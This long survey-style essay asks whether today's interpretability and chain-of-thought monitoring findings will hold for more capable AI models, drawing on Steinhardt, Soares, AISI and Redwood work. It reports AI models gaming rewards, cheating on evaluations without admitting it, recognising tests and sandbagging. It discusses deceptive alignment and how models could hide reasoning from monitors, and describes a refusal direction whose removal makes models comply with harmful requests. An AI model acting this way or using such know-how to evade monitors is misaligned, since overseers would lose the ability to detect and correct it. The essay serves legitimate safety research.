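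Yudkowsky does not expect systems to stay readable for long before this happens. In 2022 he wrote that even the contents of GPT-3 were very likely "incredibly alien", so people would not understand them even if they could see them. Later work on similar models counts against the strongest version of this claim. For example, the "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an ordinary human concept. But most of that model's mechanisms remain unexplained, and people will recognise familiar concepts first.

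A model's new abilities could also escape explanation even if its concepts were familiar. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers discuss a common way to score an explanation, by substituting it for part of a model and measuring how much of the model's predictive performance remains. One participant pointed out that GPT-2 small, an early and weak model, is most of the way to GPT-4 on this kind of scale. By a rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5, so it might leave out what made GPT-4 more capable. The other participant's best example, an explanation of a single attention head, recovered 77%, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

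The other participant called this a compelling point but replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between the models is probably concentrated in a few crucial places. If so, researchers could study those places directly, but they would have to find them first. The overall score would not help with that, because it could stay the same from one generation to the next even if the unexplained part came to include everything new.

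### Motives that appear late

We can learn little from experiments on current systems about motives those systems lack. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Steinhardt writes that most people reason about AI failures from either existing systems or humans, and he proposes thought experiments as a third guide.

He works through one in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022). Suppose a model is a perfect optimiser with a reward $R$ of its own, while its developers train it on a different reward. At each step $t$ it chooses the action $a_t$ that leads to the highest value of

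$$\sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t} R(a_s)$$

where $\gamma$ is just below 1, so the model values the future almost as much as the present. A short-sighted model would pursue $R$ at once, and training would change it. The far-sighted model does exactly what the developers reward, so that training leaves it alone, and pursues $R$ after they deploy it. The name for this is deceptive alignment. The model's behaviour in training would give no warning, and it would have the same motive to mislead any interpretability tool whose readings fed back into its training.

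Steinhardt at first found the story crazy, because it requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and models were bad at both. He later gave that intuition less weight, since both abilities are useful for many tasks and could emerge without anyone designing them. By 2026 Anthropic was tracking features in Claude Opus 4.6 for awareness of being tested, so part of what the story requires no longer seems far-fetched.

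He still doubts the story as written, because training may not produce a model that maximises any reward, a model able to make long-term plans would probably have learned the intended reward already, and complex stories about the future are almost always wrong. He expects something similar, but with many details different. In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), he gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, and calls it indefensible to rely almost wholly on either current systems or thought experiments.

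Yudkowsky puts less trust in evidence from current systems because, he argues, many problems of superintelligence will not appear while models are still weak enough to be safe. If deliberate deception of developers is typical in when it appears, about half of the other problems will first appear after it, when developers can no longer take a model's behaviour at face value. That estimate is only as good as the guess that deception appears at a typical point. Yudkowsky also expects a sharp gain in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time.

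In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explains why the safeguards might break. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. Then its abilities start to extend far beyond its training, which he calls a "sharp left turn". It still forms accurate beliefs, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

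Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking effectively, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers prefer. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people could reason in general terms, they invented condoms and used them to have fewer children.

Soares is writing about goals, so applying his argument to opacity takes an extra step. Reporting its reasoning candidly is a disposition that training may instil in a model, whereas working out what a monitor looks for is a skill. If skills carry over to new situations better than dispositions do, a model that was easy to monitor could become hard to monitor without any change in its architecture.

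Critics dispute the premise. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, cites Quintin Pope's 2023 argument that evolution provides no evidence for such a turn, and Beren Millidge's argument that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. Optimists argue that a model robustly motivated to be helpful can apply that motive in many kinds of situations. Pessimists question whether training gives it that motive or only something similar. The review traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

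### Can anyone test this in advance?

A common objection to the discontinuity view is that nobody can test it until it is too late. Soares largely accepts this about his own version and finds it inconvenient. He expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the sharp turn he predicts, so he does not count good scores as evidence against his view. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he does not name the thresholds. This is a weakness for anyone deciding how far to trust a present finding, because almost every result is compatible with his view.

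Yudkowsky says that researchers who foresee a problem can get evidence earlier by deliberately producing it in a weaker model and studying it there. Researchers now do this with model organisms. He doubts this will be enough, because they would have to foresee all of the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on more capable systems.

A sudden change can be predictable if researchers know what to measure. Steinhardt's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built by piling uranium 57 layers high. A pile of 56 layers would have done nothing, but one of 57, left alone, would have killed everyone nearby within two hours. Fermi knew in advance where the threshold was because he had a theory and took careful measurements as the pile grew. Steinhardt says AI researchers have neither Fermi's understanding nor his instruments,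 though he thinks they could acquire both.

The record of sudden changes is also mixed. Few-shot learning and grokking surprised people, but DeepMind's researchers found few large jumps on individual tasks. Steinhardt acknowledged in 2022 that larger models had so far become less brittle in unfamiliar situations, although deceptive alignment would eventually be expected to have the opposite effect. A reader objected that all of his evidence for sudden change came from experiments and did not show that philosophical argument was better at predicting it. Steinhardt replied that he was not claiming philosophy was superior. He gives data about 70% of the weight and conceptual argument 30%, and thinks most of the field is closer to 95% and 5%.

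Some apparent jumps in capability may come from how researchers measure performance. EA Crux Project's *Sharp Left Turn* cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argue this. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. It completes the whole task with probability $p^{20}$. If $p$ rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate climbs from about 1% to 36%, so steady progress on each step looks like a sudden jump on a test that counts only perfect answers.

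Monitoring may also be all-or-nothing. A model that has to keep a plan out of 20 steps of reasoning fails if it reveals the plan in any of them, so a smooth improvement in concealment at each step could produce a rapid rise in successful evasion. That rise would surprise researchers who recorded only complete evasions. Measuring slips at each step would give them a better chance of predicting it.

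### How each claim could be true alone

Suppose a developer rebuilds a current model as a looped transformer, with equal capability and no extra reinforcement learning. The new model writes out less of its reasoning, but it still represents Texas internally when working out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Here, only the claim that new architectures make models harder to read would be true. If that claim is right, readability will drop when the design changes, even at equal capability, but will not drop in models that keep the old design. Evidence that researchers could adapt their tools to the new design with ordinary effort would count against the claim.

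Suppose the developer keeps the old design but adds a lot of reinforcement learning for correct answers. The reasoning text might turn into shorthand while probes on the activations still work. This would fit the training claim, which is that reasoning becomes less readable as developers increase outcome-based training or penalties on visible thoughts, and recovers at least partly when they score reasoning differently. If the reasoning stayed plain and accurate after very heavy reinforcement learning, that would be evidence against the claim.

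According to the capability claim, models will become opaque in new ways as they grow more capable, whatever their design or training recipe. This could happen even in an ordinary transformer that writes fluent English. Such a model might rely on a scientific concept that no person has, or work out what its monitors look for and leave it out of its output. Either problem could occur without the other. For example, a very capable model might use only familiar concepts and still have a motive to hide them.

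These changes can make a model easier to understand in one way and harder in another. On the rising part of Olah's curve, a stronger model has crisper concepts, but the reinforcement learning that made it stronger could make its text harder to follow. Developers have more control over some of these changes than others. They can decline to adopt an architecture that hides reasoning, or change how they score reasoning, though either choice may reduce performance. If greater capability itself brings alien concepts or skill at concealment, developers could avoid them only by building less capable systems.

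## The view that each finding depends on a property that can lapse

On a third view, each finding depends on a particular property of current systems and will fail for later systems that lack it. These properties can be lost separately, so some findings may carry over while others do not. Someone who takes this view identifies the property behind a finding, works out what could remove it, and looks for signs that this is happening.

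### Why written reasoning is informative

Researchers have developed this view furthest for the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), co-written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gives two reasons why a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour.

The first reason is that hard tasks force a model to reason in text. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. For an early layer to use a result from a late layer, the model has to write the result as a token and read it back in. The model therefore uses the text as working memory in long calculations.

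People might still not understand the text, because a model could give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't do this, because pretraining on human writing leaves them strongly inclined to use words as people do. What they call the externalized reasoning property has two parts. On sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The need for working memory comes from the architecture and the readability comes from training, so different changes would end each one.

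A monitor can fail even if a model has this property. The model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations, or the harmful act might be too easy to need written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms will be hard enough to need it, because a model that sabotages a project or secretly copies its weights elsewhere has to plan ahead and avoid detection. They expect more exceptions as it becomes routine for people to trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

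Their second reason is that models tend to reason in text even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. Training helps explain this. Developers of reasoning models often score only the final answer, so a model doesn't lose reward for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, as it would for showing them in its answer.

A tendency to reason in writing gives less protection than a need to, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the monitors' success so far depends on each. Later tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the tendency is unreliable. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each. All five cheated, often without discussing it in their reasoning. Some wrote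 almost no reasoning for the step AISI had flagged.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk given a few months after the paper, Korbak (2025) gave a different second reason, that models struggle to suppress information even when told to. This inability could disappear as models improve, whereas a tendency can change without any gain in ability if developers change what they reward.

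### What could end it

Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is that much more reinforcement learning could cause the reasoning to drift away from legible English. Older training methods shaped models almost entirely through text that people had written or judged, whereas rewards for correct outcomes lack this human influence.

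Developers might also score the reasoning itself, for example by rewarding a model for keeping it short, valid or free of offensive content. This could make the text a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision, but it could also make models reason more safely, so Korbak and colleagues don't rule it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly allows in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that supervising the reasoning may turn out to be right even if it makes models harder to monitor.

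The third development is indirect pressure on reasoning that developers never score. The same weights often produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give attractive answers may also make its reasoning look better than it is. Human raters who can see the reasoning may let it influence their scores for the answer. If developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, this could, over several training runs, favour models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

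The fourth is a new architecture that moves long reasoning into the activations, where it would not be visible even if nobody had trained the model to hide it.

Some of these losses would be easier to notice than others. Anyone reading the reasoning could see if it had drifted into shorthand. But if training had tidied it up, it would still read well, and researchers would need other evidence to tell that it had become less accurate.

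### Five sources of evidence

In May 2026, AISI extended this approach to other kinds of oversight. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and academia. It covers five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. For each, the researchers asked what property current oversight relies on, how that property could degrade, and what technical measures could preserve it. They identified more than twenty ways these properties could degrade.

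As Taylor explains in a summary of the report, the team rated the severity and likelihood of each pathway. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and the top rating means the pathway would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood is the chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The team rated it on a standard British government scale, on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance. The ratings are the team's own judgements and do not cover substantially superhuman systems, which worry Yudkowsky most.

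The team considers written reasoning the most informative signal available to monitors, but thinks it is under significant pressure. Watching a model's actions gives a minimum level of oversight when a harmful action would be obvious, but the team does not think this is enough on its own. A model that recognises a pre-release test can behave differently in it, which already threatens the validity of some audits.

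The team considers activations a promising fallback but thinks the methods for reading them are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have started using probes in some products, while more advanced techniques remain experimental.

Memory has had less attention than the other sources. Today's systems store memories and send messages to one another in text, which an overseer can read. Future ones might store vectors instead, or keep updating their weights between sessions. If the weights keep changing, the model people use will no longer be exactly the one researchers tested.

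Honesty training, such as teaching models to confess to misbehaviour, would add a new source of evidence. Most of this work is at an early stage, and a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Many of the experts still thought that, with enough effort, honesty training could become central to oversight as models need written reasoning less.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that current oversight is likely to degrade unless someone intervenes effectively. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes existing techniques as working largely well on today's systems. By December, though, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

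### Two disagreements

The experts disagreed about whether latent-reasoning architectures will become dominant. AISI notes that if they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear.

Text is a narrow channel, which gives developers a motive to adopt architectures that reason outside it, and researchers have already built such models. But DeepMind's researchers think current methods have a head start, which these designs would have to overcome. Developers can also decide that a small gain in performance is not worth the loss of readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues ask them to weigh this before adopting such an architecture, but competition could put developers who hold back at a disadvantage.

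The experts also disagreed about how common non-human concepts will be and how much they will matter. AISI itself says that future systems may have alien concepts that people would find very hard to interpret, but the Alignment Newsletter guessed that concepts would probably stay understandable well past human level.

People who expect many alien concepts can still disagree about the consequences. An overseer may need to recognise only a few familiar concepts, such as deception or being tested, and could ignore an unfamiliar one from chemistry. Recognising only the familiar concepts would not be enough if the unfamiliar ones were part of a harmful plan. AISI proposes testing interpretability tools on chess programs that play better than any person and on models trained on biological data, where researchers might find alien concepts without waiting for a superhuman general system.

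### Working through one finding

Suppose researchers find that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought catches attempted sabotage that a monitor of its actions would miss. If the sabotage is hard, the finding rests mainly on the model's need to write. Let $n$ be the number of consecutive reasoning steps the sabotage requires, and $d$ the number the model can perform without writing anything. The model must put part of its reasoning into text as long as

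$$n > d$$

A new architecture could increase $d$ suddenly, or $d$ could rise gradually as models get better at using the layers they already have. If the rise is gradual, the finding would fail first for the easiest kinds of sabotage, and the monitor might still catch the hardest kinds long afterward.

*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests several ways to notice such a change. One is to measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. This gives a rough guide to how large $d$ could be, but it does not show how much of that depth the model has learned to use.

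A second measure is no-CoT capability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can do without writing any reasoning. This tends to rise with overall capability, so a higher score alone is not a sign of a new kind of opacity. Redwood Research proposes checking whether a new design or training method raises no-CoT capability more than the gain in overall capability would predict, based on past models.

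A dispute in September 2026 showed why outsiders want such measurements. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that OpenAI's Astra model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both had co-written the paper with Korbak. Solving such problems without writing out the reasoning suggests that $d$ is high, but the cause could be a new architecture or better use of an old one. Redwood wants independent evaluators to verify the depth of all models near the frontier, including those companies use only internally.

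Researchers can also test the finding directly. In Redwood Research's proposed stress test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without a monitor catching it. The researchers first ask the model to avoid detection, then search for a better prompt, and finally train it to evade the monitor. Some training is necessary because the model might be deliberately underperforming. If the model succeeds after a simple request, the original finding no longer holds for that task.

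To compare results across models, researchers need a measure on which a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 0. The paper also found that models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought, as one would expect if longer chains contain more of their reasoning.

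These tests measure what the model can do without writing text, or what it can hide from a monitor. They don't measure whether it uses the text it does write. To check that, Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the reasoning and seeing whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may not be using the text to reach its answer.

### How far this view can be trusted

The main advantage of this view is that people can test it piece by piece. A forecast about latent reasoning can be wrong without affecting one about probes, whereas almost any current result is compatible with Soares's sharp left turn. The view also applies to discouraging findings. Circuit tracing, for example, has a low success rate partly because it can't explain attention patterns. A better tool could remove that limitation and raise the success rate, and the finding would then no longer hold.

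*Loss of Oversight* forecasts that oversight will probably degrade unless someone intervenes. This is harder to test, because if oversight survives, the forecast's defenders can credit an intervention. The ratings of individual pathways are more useful, since each covers a particular problem and a period in which it may arise.

Another difficulty is that researchers can monitor only the properties someone has thought of. Evidence from behavioural tests depended on models not recognising the tests, even if researchers had not stated that assumption.

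The most serious weakness is that several properties may lapse together. If developers move to systems that reason, remember and communicate in activations, overseers could lose readable text for all three at once. If three safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, when the failures are independent, but 30% when they all have the same cause. AISI warns that the pressures could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties.

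Taylor wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons. The report also recommends that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training, choosing ones unlikely to fail in the same way as those they train against. Whether a source is a good backup depends on what changes. For example, probes might remain useful after a change of architecture even if written reasoning does not, but a model with the motive and skill to hide its plans might defeat both.

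## Whether larger networks are harder to read inside

Of the changes that could invalidate a white-box finding, an increase in network size is the easiest to study, because developers often release one design in several sizes and researchers can run the same experiment on each. A larger network has more parts to explain, but it is less clear whether each part is also harder to explain, and the evidence on that has changed substantially since 2023.

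### The evidence of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 looked at passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what it responded to. It then used only that description to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. Descriptions were scored by how well these guesses correlated with the real values, and most did not score well. Nick Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. OpenAI also found that the method did worse on larger models, and suggested that their later layers might be harder to explain.

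Two months later, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Tom Lieberum tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it knows the right answer. Existing methods for finding the components involved worked at this size without much adaptation, and pointed to a fairly small set of MLPs and attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step, of which each layer has many). Explaining what those components did was harder. The heads that selected the correct letter seemed to track something like "the Nth item in a list", but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, this explained only part of the heads' behavior.

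In May 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The model could list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Only OpenAI compared models of different sizes, although people often cite these results together as evidence that interpretability does not scale. Anthropic's unexplained share might have been just as large in a smaller model with a proportionately smaller dictionary. The Chinchilla results were mixed, and researchers only partly understand how small models do the task.

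### What would count as the same mechanism

To compare networks of different sizes, researchers have to decide what it would mean to find the same thing in each. They can't simply look in the same place, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

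- *functional*: they do the same job;
- *developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training;
- *positional*: they sit at a similar depth;
- *relational*: they connect to other components in the same way;
- *configurational*: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott thinks only the functional match is necessary, since different systems can do the same job in different ways. Further matches make it more plausible that two circuits are the same.

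Trott tested timing and position on a very simple pattern, in which a head attends from each token to the one just before it. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the strength of the pattern in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The models came from Pythia, a family of models released for research, and had 14, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training.

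The timing was very consistent across all four sizes. The pattern emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to every model explained 95% of the variance. Larger models developed it slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The position of the strongest heads was much less regular. They were in layer 3 in some of the 14-million-parameter models and layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. A researcher looking for this mechanism in a bigger model would therefore have to identify the heads by their behaviour, but would probably find a clearer example.

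Every model learns to look back one token, as expected, because doing so helps any model predict text. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, are useful for the same reason. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, and Trott considers them promising candidates for a mechanism that generalises. There is no similar reason to expect a standard circuit for deceiving an overseer. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what function they served. The largest Pythia model in the test was less than a hundredth of the size of Chinchilla.

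### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Safety researchers often care more about a single direction in a model's activations than about a whole mechanism. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction found in one model could be translated into another. They used 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

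Their main example is a refusal direction. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They also built a correctness direction, which scores candidate answers to a question, and a probe that detects whether a review is positive or negative.

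To translate between models, they gave both the same prompts and recorded one vector from each. If $x_i$ is the source model's vector for prompt $i$ and $y_i$ is the target's, they looked for the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (x_iW + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large weights to keep the map from fitting noise. Nobody has to label the prompts. To carry a direction across, the researchers multiply it by $W$ and rescale it. They then compare its effect with that of a direction built in the target model itself. A recovery of 100% means the carried direction works as well as the native one, and a recovery above 100% means it works better.

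A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the refusal effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised this to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size made little difference. The refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% of the effect in one with 70 billion, and the larger model's direction recovered 96% in the smaller one.

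The failures have a simple explanation. If none of the mapping prompts is harmful, the activations barely vary along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so there is nothing from which to learn where that direction should go. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score $c$, which is 1 if the data fully span the direction and 0 if they do not vary along it at all. Provided that the two models correspond linearly on these prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the native one satisfies

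$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. For refusal, the ordinary questions gave a coverage of 0.88 and the extra prompts raised it to 0.995. With $\kappa = 1$, the most favourable value, the largest possible angle falls from about 28° to about 6°.

Whether the mapping data covers a tool's needs depends on the exact text the tool is applied to. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a science test, yet the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the correctness direction's benefit on ARC. That direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the mapping data contained only questions. Using unlabelled pairs of questions and answers raised the figure to 88%. Usama and Chang reported much weaker transfer for their correctness probe, though it had the slightly different task of predicting whether a model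 would get a question right.

The native directions also allow a direct comparison of models by size. The table shows how often the correctness direction built inside each model picked the right answer on ARC, with the model's ordinary zero-shot score in brackets.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% (37%) at 1B | 69% (53%) at 8B | 82% (58%) at 70B |
| Qwen2.5 | 49% (45%) at 1.5B | 78% (52%) at 7B | 93% (58%) at 72B |
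| Gemma 2 | 65% (52%) at 2.6B | 85% (64%) at 9B | 89% (64%) at 27B |

In every family, the direction worked better in the larger models, and its advantage over the ordinary score also grew. This trend alone does not show that larger models' activations are more neatly organized, because larger models also contain more scientific knowledge and so have more correct answers for a direction to reveal. Even most of the small models represented sentiment well, and the native probe scored 92% on it in both the smallest and largest Llama models. There is no sign that size makes a model harder to read, at least for these simple concepts.

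One reason for caution is that a tool that works at one depth in a small model may need to be placed at a different depth in a large one. The refusal direction worked at half depth in nearly every model, but in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model it had no effect at any strength until the researchers moved it to three-quarters depth. They also measured recovery only in targets where the native tool worked. An earlier study by Syed, which they cite, transferred a misalignment direction across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much as the transferred one.

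Coverage may be a bigger obstacle for the tools that matter most to safety. Researchers can easily write 16 harmful requests, but to transfer a detector of deliberate deception to a new model, they would need prompts that make both models deceive deliberately, and they may not know which prompts do that.

### A model built to be readable

Developers can also try to make networks readable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs did this and measured readability at many sizes. Just before the step that turns the final vector into token probabilities, Guide Labs inserts a module that splits the vector into three parts. The first is a sum of known concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000 with human-readable labels. The second is a sum of concepts that the model learns for itself and nobody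 has labelled. The third is a remainder. Because the next step is linear, developers can calculate each part's contribution to any token exactly.

The researchers trained models across a thousandfold range of computation and tracked four measures: whether the module recognised the right concepts in a text, how well the known and unknown parts stayed separate, how much of each prediction came through concepts instead of the remainder, and whether the tokens that a known concept promoted matched its label. To each they fitted a curve of the form

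$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training and $e$ is the value the measure approaches as $C$ grows. All four improved with scale. The fits also predicted most of the results for a much larger model, Steerling-8B. A language model acting as judge, for example, rated the match between concepts and tokens at 3.77 out of 5, against a prediction of 3.87.

The headline that interpretability improves with scale needs some qualification. The third measure is

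$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

and Steerling-8B scored 0.876 on it. This does not mean that people can understand 88% of a prediction, because the numerator includes the unlabelled concepts, of which there are three times as many as labelled ones. The library also stayed the same size throughout. The concept module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, so the curves partly record how networks improve as they outgrow an oversized component.

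The measure of separation, where lower is better, shows how hard it can be to predict readability from small models. The curve based on computation alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and the finished model scored better, at 1.55. A second curve, which treated parameters and training tokens separately and fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, so the model did much worse than that curve predicted. During the last third of pretraining, the known and unknown parts had become entangled and the score had risen to about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues, who had not seen this in their small-scale experiments, attribute it to the training schedule. They designed a further stage of training partly to correct it, so the final score also reflects that stage.

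Steering had a similar problem. Adding a concept's vector should make the model write about that concept, but in a late pretraining checkpoint, roughly a third of the tested concepts never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the model never having encountered such interventions in training, and they added them to the later stage.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that a model can be designed to be readable without losing much performance, at least at 8 billion parameters. We can infer little from this about ordinary models, which weren't trained to route predictions through labelled concepts.

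### Were single neurons readable all along?

The low figure for neurons in 2023 was one reason the field stopped studying them individually. In October that year, Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. A standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed such mixtures to superposition and began using sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

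Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition, argued in an October 2026 essay that it was largely mistaken. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-like shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision of the essay makes clear that the neuron still responds to cats and cars. It also responds to the corner of a pool table. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron starts responding to related things as it learns. For example, one language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

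In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, so a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two clean poles. He says the exact figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single concept.

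The figures of 1.7% and 90% for readable neurons are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The model, the tools and the criterion all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model had not changed since 2023, so most of the apparent gain came from how he examined it and what he accepted as an explanation.

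His experiments on image models bear more directly on size. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, and found them broadly readable throughout. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original architecture had been easy to interpret, but at least 99% were with the improved design and the same size and training data. The design of the network mattered far more than its size here, and Olah's old comparison of InceptionV1 with weaker image models may partly reflect architectural faults.

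Other researchers have since found more support for using neurons as units for interpreting models, mostly by asking narrower questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, though it looks like an arbitrary mixture if judged only by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

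*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers deleted a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, the substitution undid 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. The 2.9% rise in error is also not trivial, because the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a similar scale seems small.

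Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and does not much change the overall outlook for interpretability, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that knowing what each neuron does would not guarantee a complete understanding, because a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

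Nanda's objection concerns what people can do with readable neurons, and the results there are respectable but not dramatic. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the researchers selected neurons by their descriptions and effects. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a trained classifier. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models.

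On balance, the claim that individual neurons are mostly uninterpretable now looks overstated. This fits an earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that a small set of neurons can describe a circuit. Networks as a whole may still be hard to understand, since most of the remaining difficulty lies in how neurons combine.

### Beyond 72 billion parameters

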